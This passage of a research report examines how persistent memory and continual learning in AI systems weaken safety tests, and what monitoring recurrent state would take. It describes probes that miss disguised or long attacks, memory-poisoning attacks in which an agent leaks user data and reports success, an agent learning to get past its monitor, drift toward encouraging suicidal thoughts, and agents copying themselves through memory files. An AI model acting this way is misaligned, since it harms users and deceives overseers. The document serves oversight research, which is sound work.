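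Neither Moonshot nor NVIDIA describes a product that loads the state from an old session into a new one without the text. But anyone who runs the open models could build one, since the software already saves and restores the state.

### Updating weights during use is still research

Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), wrote early in the year that no frontier model could learn by changing its weights during use. "Continual learning" is the usual name in this debate for what a system goes on learning after release. In May, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), divided it into three levels:

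- learning within the context of one session, which is in wide use
- learning through an external store that lasts across sessions, which is also in wide use
- learning through changes to the system's parameters, which researchers are still developing

Recurrent state does not fit any single category in this scheme. If the operator clears it after each session, it belongs with learning in context. If the operator saves it, it lasts as long as an external store but is as hard to read as a change to the parameters.

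Knoche expects learning in weights to reach frontier models before long, and gives two research designs as examples, Titans (described earlier) and its successor, Hope. Hope replaces the fixed layers between attention layers with a chain of layers that update at different rates. Fast layers pick up new material, and slower ones retain it for longer. In one experiment, a model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost most of its ability in the first language after studying the second, but with three levels of updating layers, it did almost as well as if it had studied only one.

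In the largest published experiments with these designs, Titans had 760 million parameters and Hope, when trained from scratch, had 1.3 billion. The researchers also added Hope's updating layers to an existing model with 8 billion. Cost is another obstacle. A server saves money by processing many users' requests together, which it can do because they all use the same weights. Much of that saving disappears if each user's copy has different weights. Kimi K3 largely avoids this problem because its users share the slow weights and have separate copies only of the much smaller fast-weight matrices. Knoche expects learning in weights to be used first for updates that a company computes offline and shares among many users, or for custom models for large firms.

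### Memory kept as text

Knoche describes several common forms of external text memory. Chat products summarise conversations into a user profile and put it in the model's context at the start of the next conversation. Coding agents read a file of instructions and notes at the start of each session. Other systems search a document store and insert the relevant passages into the context. When an agent's context fills up, the software may replace the record of hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens. A person can read what each of these systems has stored, although the summary may leave out something that mattered.

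Text memory can improve a model's performance considerably. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested two models with frozen weights, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, on 97 banking tasks. In each task, the model talked to a customer played by another model, searched about 700 policy documents, and changed records in a database. The model succeeded if the final records were correct.

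Each model attempted every task four times. After an attempt, it could write a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" in a shared memory, which it could search in later attempts. In one version, the model found out only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The control models could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.

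| Memory available | Mistral Large, success rate | Claude Sonnet 5, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Lessons from knowing only success or failure | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Lessons written by the other model | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. A test of only the first attempt would have missed almost half of the tasks the model could solve by the fourth, with its weights unchanged.

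Each model also benefited from the rules the other had written. Mistral Large, the weaker model, did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own, mainly because Sonnet had solved many more of the tasks that Mistral could not. For each model, the borrowed rules helped in about 31% of attempts at tasks that it had never solved without memory but the other had solved at least once. For one of the models, this figure is based on only seven tasks.

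This is narrower than learning a job in general, because the models repeated the same 97 tasks, sometimes after seeing the correct actions. Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory did more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the model had to recognise when a rule applied. But the success rate on first attempts stayed close to the control's, even though by the end of that round the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. The lessons therefore seem to have helped little beyond the tasks that produced them. The study ran each condition once, and its authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

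One model can use text that another has saved, because both read English. It generally couldn't use another model's saved fast-weight matrix, because its own slow weights would produce different keys. Text is therefore more useful to an auditor, who can read it with any model or with none, but it also spreads more easily between models.

### Why learning after release weakens earlier tests

Safety testers usually examine one version of a model and assume that users will get the same one. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant to show how this assumption could fail. The assistant updates its weights as people accept or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it helps security researchers and learns how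 to exploit software flaws. Many users who object to its refusals turn out to have a good reason, so it also learns to refuse less often. The test results no longer describe the assistant, even though nobody has attacked it.

Testing the assistant repeatedly may not solve the problem, because it could also learn from the tests how to pass them. Barez is particularly concerned that learning changes the same weights that hold a model's safety training, with nothing to protect that training. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that test-time training can weaken the safeguards a model acquired in training.

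Knoche describes a subtler way for safeguards to fail, in which a model may keep its rule against deception but change what it classifies as deception, so that the rule no longer applies to the same requests. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2026), warns that many methods of testing and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model.

Subramani and Arike make the most detailed case in their essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026). In the third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), they point out that developers can currently apply safety measures after all other training, but if the system keeps learning, later experience can undo those measures.

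Testers could try to reproduce that experience by filling a memory with as much invented material as an assistant would collect over several months. The way real events build on each other is much harder to reproduce, a point Subramani and Arike take from the researcher Alex Mallen. For example, what an assistant learns in March may change the advice it gives in April, which may change what its users tell it in May. Testers could instead examine running copies at regular intervals, but this would be expensive. Or they could test without any long history and hope that the results still apply.

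Learning after release also makes filtering training data less effective. Developers can remove dangerous material before training, but a system that learns in use may find it later. A malicious user could also supply it in pieces that each look harmless.

Subramani and Arike also expect memory to make a model's reflections on its goals more important. A model that tries to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and may decide that one matters more. If it has memory, that conclusion can influence later sessions, and any other copies that share the memory, instead of disappearing when the session ends. This is a prediction about future systems, although agents working on the same software project already share files of notes.

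Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why a large set of simulated histories might miss dangerous ones. A system could be so sensitive that a tiny difference in early experience leads to very different behaviour. If such a difference doubled with each session, it would be about a million times as large after 20 sessions. A system could also settle into one of several stable patterns, and every simulation might end in a harmless one. A single example can show that either problem exists, but ruling them out requires knowledge of every possible history. Pacchiardi and colleagues present both as possibilities and call for experiments to measure how common they are.

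These problems could also affect text memory. A stored note can influence which notes the system retrieves and writes next, and so reinforce itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that long conversations can already make models less capable and weaken their safeguards, even when the weights are frozen and the model has no lasting memory.

### Why present forms of memory are easier to manage

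Some people who warn about learning after release also make some of the strongest arguments that present memory is safe. Barez distinguishes changes to the weights from the memory features of current chatbots, which look up information and put it in the context. An operator can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. He also writes that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and may still be quite far off by the standards of AI. Knoche accepts that text memory, longer contexts and better models might be enough for any practical purpose, so developers might not need learning in weights.

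Subramani and Arike think all the risks they describe are much more severe if what a system learns is hard to read and can make it arbitrarily different from the version that testers examined. They are cautiously optimistic that tests before release will remain adequate for systems whose learning is limited and stored as text. Text memory would give overseers something extra to monitor, and a filter could check what the system had kept instead of everything it had read. In a later essay, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), they favour methods that would encourage developers to use text.

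They also think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems whose learning is both unreadable and unlimited. Companies may keep such systems for internal research and release tested snapshots of them. This could change if open models of the riskier kind became widespread and performed much better.

One disadvantage of storing memory as text is that if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could copy itself by giving those files to another model, without stealing any weights. Subramani and Arike still worry more about unreadable memories that many copies share.

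Learning in recurrent state may also be preferable to learning in parameters. If the slow weights stay frozen, the safety training in them remains intact, and clearing the state restores the version that testers examined. But an operator who updates the slow weights can also restore the tested version by reloading the original file. Either way, a full reset discards everything useful the system has learned, which gives the operator a reason to avoid it.

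| | Text notes | Saved recurrent state | Slow weights updated in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes, if there is not too much | Partly, with experimental tools | Partly, with experimental tools |
| Can the operator remove one item? | Yes, but other notes may repeat it | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| How can the operator return to the tested version? | Delete the notes | Clear the state | Reload the original weights |
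| Can a different model use it? | Yes | Generally not | Generally not |
| Does comparing the slow weights reveal it? | No | No | Yes |
| Present use across sessions | Common | Prefix caches tied to the original text | Research |

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Barez's warning concerns weights that change during use, while the reassurance concerns memory that people can read and edit. A saved recurrent state fits neither description. It leaves the slow weights frozen, so by Barez's test it counts as ordinary memory rather than continual learning, but nobody can read it reliably or delete a single item from it. For oversight, whether people can read and edit the memory matters more than whether engineers call it weights or context.

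### Interviews by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Loss of Oversight*, a wider survey of expert opinion, in May 2026. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed published research, and added their own analysis. They treated memory as one of five sources of information for overseers, along with a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activations, and training that makes it more honest.

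According to Taylor's summary of the report, current AI systems store memories and communicate with other systems in text, which helps people oversee them. Future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to keep memory in text where possible. They expect much of the current basis for oversight to erode unless developers act, and they do not think tools that read a model's internal state are mature enough to make up for the loss.

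They are less pessimistic about the present. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) concludes that existing methods largely work well for today's systems. Taylor personally thinks people can usually catch deliberate misbehaviour by current models. But current oversight depends on features that developers could change, and the report describes more than twenty ways it could get worse.

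The experts disagreed about several of these, including whether models that reason in hidden states will replace those that reason in text. Models that reason in hidden states could have a much greater opaque serial depth. The experts also disagreed about how much can be learned from tests that tempt a model to misbehave.

The report rates each danger by likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These figures are the judgements of informed people and aren't based on a record of past failures. They are useful for deciding what to prepare for, but not for estimating how often memory in deployed systems causes harm.

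Switching from text to unreadable memory may also take less new technology than the report's examples suggest. An operator of Kimi K3 or Nemotron 3.5 Lightning would only have to keep the saved state after discarding the text, and people outside the company might not notice. UK AISI warns more generally that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could disappear unnoticed.

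## What monitoring a changing internal state requires

Suppose a company has not reset its assistant's recurrent state since January. In March the assistant reads a forged email saying that a supplier has moved from Turin to Lyon, and in June it sends goods to the wrong address. An overseer would need more than the slow weights to catch the error before June or explain it afterwards. The table lists six things that would help.

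| Requirement | What it offers | Main cost | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of the inputs or the state | Shows when and how the copy learned something | Storage, replay time and privacy | Servers already save states, to avoid rereading text |
| A state reader that still works late in a deployment | Shows concepts the copy has stored | Repeated checking and refitting | Published tests on recurrent states use short texts |
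| A measure of how far the state has moved | Draws attention to unusual change | Little computing, but some false alarms | Experiments on conversations of up to 15 turns |
| Fixed questions for a duplicate of the current state | Shows which answers have changed | Running the duplicate on every question | Small experiments on transformers |
| Limits on what the system may store | Keeps some harmful material from lasting | Some useful learning | Experiments on activations and text memories |
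| The power to reset or roll back | Removes what the copy has learned | Useful learning goes too | Clearing the state is routine |

### Keeping a record

An input log would show that the Lyon address came from an email and who appeared to have sent it. A series of saved states would show when the assistant's memory changed, if someone could read or query them. The two kinds of record differ greatly in size.

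In the 36-layer example used earlier, one copy of the fast weights takes about 38 MB. Saving a copy every 1,000 tokens over a million tokens gives

1,000 copies × 38 MB = 38 GB

The text of those million tokens takes 4 to 5 MB, roughly 8,000 times less. But an overseer who keeps only the text has to run it through the model again to recover a state, and the recovered state may not exactly match the original.

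Keeping a full text log and saving the state only every 100,000 tokens takes much less storage than saving it frequently. A million tokens then take about 380 MB, and the model can recover any state between two saves by rereading fewer than 100,000 tokens. An assistant that saved its state once a night would need about 14 GB a year, which is little for one user, but a company with a million users would need 14 million GB a year.

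Storage requirements differ for other designs. A transformer's cache keeps its old entries, so the cache at the end of a text already contains the cache at every earlier point. Monitoring a hybrid model requires saving both its cache and a series of copies of its fast weights. For the TTT-E2E model with 88 million changing parameters, each copy would take 176 MB, so saving one every 1,000 tokens would take 176 GB per million tokens.

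Capturing a model's internal states is feasible, since prefix caching already saves them. The obstacle may be privacy, because an archive of states can preserve traces of documents that the operator has promised to delete.

### Probes in daily use at Google

Google already uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, in its user-facing Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes in the paper are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each one takes the activations from one middle layer, scores each token and combines the scores into a verdict on the whole prompt. Because the model computes these activations anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a second language model that reads the prompt.

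Combining the token scores was the hard part. Suppose 10 consecutive attack tokens score 8 each, and the 990 harmless tokens around them score −1 each. The average is (80 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.91, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt classifies it as harmless. A probe that takes the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens gets 8 and flags the prompt.

The researchers tested this on long prompts that combined attacks with large amounts of code on related subjects. The ordinary long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

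| Monitor | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight, without long training prompts | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| The same design, with long training prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
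| Probe that takes the highest 10-token average, without long training prompts | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts solved most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The 10-token design did nearly as well without that expense. But a probe can be too sensitive to single tokens. One that added up the highest single-token scores from 20 separate detectors caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

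The best arrangement used a probe for clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When errors were weighted by seriousness, it did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. However, the 10-token probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, and Kramár and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop people who adapt their attacks to the defence.

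These probes detect harmful requests, not what a model has learned, and they do not read recurrent state. They show that it is practical for a company to read activations for every prompt, but also that a probe can pass its tests on short inputs and then miss almost every attack in long ones. Changing how the probe combined its scores fixed most of this failure, so the activations for an attack must have stayed recognisable even deep into a long prompt. But the long prompts only added existing code to an attack, whereas a long conversation may change how the model represents its subject.

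### Readers that go out of date

Conversations on a single subject can have a much stronger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, a transformer. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and read the residual stream at the word "yes" or "no". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores later swap, it contributes −3, because the probe now scores the false answer well above the true one.

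In a warm-up experiment, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of the real answer. After a few turns, the probe classified false answers as true. It may have learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to identify true answers in both situations.

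The improved probe still failed in longer role-plays. In one, the model's lines claimed it was conscious. In another, they described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called the model a god. The probe stayed roughly as accurate as before on general science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about the subject of each conversation. This happened whether Gemma had written its own lines or the researchers had replayed a script. When the script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

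Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing, and that its knowledge doesn't change. On this view, the probe may correctly track what counts as true within the role. It still doesn't help an overseer detect falsehoods, because it fails on the subjects the copy has dealt with most. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion one, so the problem may grow with model size. Edits to the activations also became unreliable, and sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

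This is the closest available test of whether readers go out of date, but the conversations lasted only a few turns, and the model was familiar with the idea of a true answer from the start. No published study seems to have tested the harder case by fitting a reader to a language model's early recurrent state and then applying it late in a long deployment, or after the model had learned a new concept. Wang and Reid, who fitted their state lenses to short passages, suggest that future lenses could take the context into account.

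Recurrent models can themselves fail on states they did not meet in training, which is good reason to expect problems in monitoring those states. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) measured the states of a small Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. By token 8,192, the spread of the numbers in its state had almost doubled. Larger Mamba-2 models also became much worse at predicting text beyond the training length. They attribute this to "unexplored states": training starts every text from an empty state, so the model adapts to the states that occur early in a text and handles later ones badly.

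To fix this, the researchers trained the models for another 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, starting each text from the state left behind by a different text. Models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could then handle texts of 128,000. Fitting a state reader to states from long runs might help it in the same way. But the reader would still cover only the kinds of states it was fitted to, and a copy of the model that had learned something unusual could have a state unlike any of them.

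A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to teach a copy an invented concept, such as a company's private name for a type of contract, after 1,000, 100,000 and a million tokens. Researchers could then compare the original reader with one refitted to late states. If only the refitted reader detected the concept, the original had gone out of date. If neither detected it but the copy still used the concept correctly, both readers would be missing something that matters. If the copy no longer used it, the state might have lost it.

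### Measuring how far the state has moved

An overseer could use a measure of how far a model's internal state has moved to decide which of many running copies to examine first, without translating that state into words. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed such a measure for the activations of three open transformers with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged its activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the model's average when it was behaving normally. This gives a direction in the activations, called the assistant axis, and a reply's position along it shows how closely the model is keeping to its usual role.

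The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

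Drift of this kind can lead a model to give harmful answers. In one simulated conversation, a user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. To measure the link between drift and harm, Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. The correlation between its position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation. The correlation was not stronger partly because distance from the assistant does not distinguish good characters from bad ones. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

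The measure is also a poor guide to what has built up over a conversation. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would lie, so much of the movement may reflect the current subject. The movement can also reverse. After a prompt had made Qwen play a dealer in inside information, a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its usual position. It then refused to help with a fake passport in about half of the trials. The assistant with the false Lyon address might never leave its usual position.

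For recurrent models, the size of the state is an even cruder guide. After Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the small Mamba-2 model further, its state was larger at almost every position, yet it handled long texts better. They also used a more informative measure, effective remembrance, which compares the model's next-word probabilities after reading the whole text with those after reading only the recent part from an empty state. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences.

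For example, suppose the assistant with its full history gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.7, "Turin" 0.2 and all other words 0.1. With only the past week's text, it gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. The score ranges from 0, when the older material makes no difference to the prediction, to 1, when the two predictions have nothing in common. An overseer could use it to find subjects on which old material still affects the answers. The score would not show whether the old material was true, and the overseer would detect the change of address only if someone asked about the supplier.

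### Testing a duplicate of the current state

An overseer can copy the assistant's state, ask the copy a set of questions and then delete the copy. The running assistant learns nothing from the test. Repeating the same questions every week shows which answers have changed, even if nobody can read the state.

The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues show both the value and a weakness of this method. The researchers recorded how often Gemma answered each kind of question correctly before and after the two role-plays.

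| Subject of the questions | No conversation | After the consciousness role-play | After the chakra role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

A tester who asked only about general facts would have seen a drop of four points and probably concluded that little had changed. A useful set of test questions therefore needs to cover the copy's own work, such as suppliers' addresses, who may approve a payment and which requests it should refuse. A log of the inputs helps the tester choose these questions. An outside tester can't know the answers to many of them, but can also ask a fresh copy the same questions and check any differences with the client.

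Regular testing takes a moderate amount of computation. If a test has 200 questions and each takes 100 tokens to ask and answer, one round takes 20,000 tokens. For an assistant that reads 30,000 tokens a day, weekly testing would add about 10% to that total. Long tasks are more likely to reveal changed strategies, but they would take far more tokens.

Monitoring results also have to stay out of the assistant's memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that sees how a monitor scores its work, and learns from it, is in effect training to get past the monitor. The essay recommends keeping a trusted monitor's weights fixed and giving it as little access as possible to the agent's memories, because they could make the monitor less trustworthy. But without those memories, the monitor may not understand what the agent is doing. For example, a monitor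 that reads a note that "the usual arrangement" applies to an invoice can't tell whether the payment is right unless it knows the arrangement.

### Limiting what the system stores

The other option is to stop harmful material before it becomes part of a lasting memory. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the software could do this by fixing the decay α at 1 and the write strength β at 0 while the model reads a suspicious passage, which leaves the matrix unchanged. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu mention earlier work in which researchers skipped tokens in Mamba's state updates, though the purpose was to help the model with long texts, not safety.

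A purely recurrent model couldn't summarise an email without storing something from it. The operator could instead use a copy of the state to process the email and answer the question, then delete the copy. If the main assistant read the answer, that text would still enter its memory, so the filter would have to check it too. In a hybrid model, the operator would also have to keep the email out of the attention cache.

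Lu and colleagues tested a different kind of limit, which they call activation capping. It prevents activations from moving too far from the assistant's usual range. If h is the activation, v a vector of length 1 along the assistant axis and τ the lowest permitted position, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, an activation at position 7 stays the same, because the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0. An activation at position 2 gets an extra 3v, which moves it to 5. The researchers applied the rule to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model identified the signs of serious distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

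The cap also affects what the model stores, because later layers compute their cache entries from the capped activations. But it limits movement in only one direction and would not stop the model from storing a false address. A filter would probably miss the address too, since a supplier's change of address looks like ordinary business.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests correcting systems that update their weights in use. Each day, before putting such a system back to work, the developer could give it a small amount of training that reinforces its intended character.

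### Resetting and rolling back

Clearing the state is the surest way to remove a false memory, but it also removes everything else the copy has learned since January. Removing only the email is much harder because, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out, there is no straightforward way to remove earlier text from a recurrent state. An operator who wants to keep the rest needs a saved state from before the error.

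Saved states also help the operator find when an answer changed. Suppose there are 1,000 saved states and the answer to "Where is the supplier?" changed only once. The operator can ask the middle state the question, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Ten questions are enough to find the interval containing the change, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The operator can then check the log for what the assistant read during that interval.

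If the email arrived at token 412,300 and the operator saved the state every 1,000 tokens, the best starting point is the state at token 412,000. The operator could load it and replay the rest of the log without the email. But the log also contains the assistant's own words, so if the assistant wrote "Lyon" in a summary in April, replaying that summary would reintroduce the error.

If the assistant wrote new replies during the replay, the client's recorded messages might no longer fit them. Lu and colleagues replayed users' original messages to capped models and found that the conversations still flowed fairly well. But these were single conversations, and a mismatch could grow over several months of work. An operator might have to search the log for every mention of Lyon, or discard everything the assistant had learned since March.

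### Requiring lasting memory to be text

This monitoring would be easier if the assistant kept only text between sessions. An overseer could search its notes for "Lyon", see when the entry appeared, and delete it. Comparing two versions of the notes would show every change.

Even when people can read such notes, the harmful one can be hard to spot. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but does nothing, while another looks like routine guidance but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent follows that guidance, leaks the user's details and reports a successful booking.

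To find out which memory causes the harm, the researchers return the agent to a recorded point just before it acts. They let it continue once with its original memories and once with a single memory rewritten to remove any suspect instruction. They check whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a breach of the rules or allowed the task to succeed. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

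Running these comparisons for every memory while a user waits would be too slow. Pan and colleagues therefore ran them in advance and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, DriftGuard, to predict the results. DriftGuard scores each retrieved memory before the agent acts, and another model rewrites the risky ones. This adds 1.5 seconds to a task on average, while direct replay takes about 20 times as long.

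The table compares DriftGuard with Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model tested. Claude Opus 5 received the same information as DriftGuard, plus some worked examples. Each detector was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless memories.

| Test set | Share of memories that are harmful | Found by Claude Opus 5 | Found by DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53.2% | 66.8% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
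| MPBench | 4.1% | 39.8% | 55.2% |

So even a leading model given every memory missed around half of the harmful ones. Of 1,000 memories on MPBench, about 41 would be harmful. DriftGuard would flag 23 of them along with 96 harmless ones, so only about one in five flagged memories would be harmful.

DriftGuard worked much better as a defence than these figures suggest. Across three kinds of attack and three other test sets, it cut the attackers' success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%. A language model that only inspected the memories left the rate at 9–20%. False alarms do less harm here than in most monitoring, because the system rewrites a flagged memory and tries to keep its useful content. The agents also completed more of their tasks with DriftGuard. But Pan and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test set, using examples similar to those in it, and they do not promise the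 same protection against new kinds of attack.

DriftGuard worked considerably worse without the record of what the agent had done so far. How dangerous a memory is depends on the situation in which the agent uses it, so an overseer who reads only the notes may miss the danger. Pan and colleagues also changed only one memory at a time, which can miss harm that arises from several memories combined. They cite an attack that splits a harmful instruction into pieces that each look harmless.

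A text-only rule could also make the assistant less capable, though it is unclear by how much. An assistant that reads about 11 million tokens a year cannot keep them all in its context, so it has to choose what to write down and which notes to consult later. Some things are hard to put into words, such as the tone a particular client prefers, which an assistant might learn from hundreds of small corrections. The experiments with text memory described earlier did not compare notes with a saved recurrent state, so they do not show whether notes work as well.

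The assistant's notes may also be an incomplete or inaccurate record of what it learns in its cache and recurrent state during a session. If the operator keeps that state as well, the notes only partly describe a memory that remains unreadable. A text-only rule therefore has to require the operator to clear everything except the text, and specify how often. Clearing the state every night limits unreadable learning to a day's worth, but the rule has little effect if a session can last six months.

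An overseer could check how much the notes leave out by giving them to a fresh copy of the assistant, then asking that copy and a duplicate of the running assistant the same questions. If the duplicate answers "Lyon" and the fresh copy answers "Turin", the change of address is in the state but not in the notes. If both answer "Lyon", the error is probably in the notes, where a person can find and correct it.
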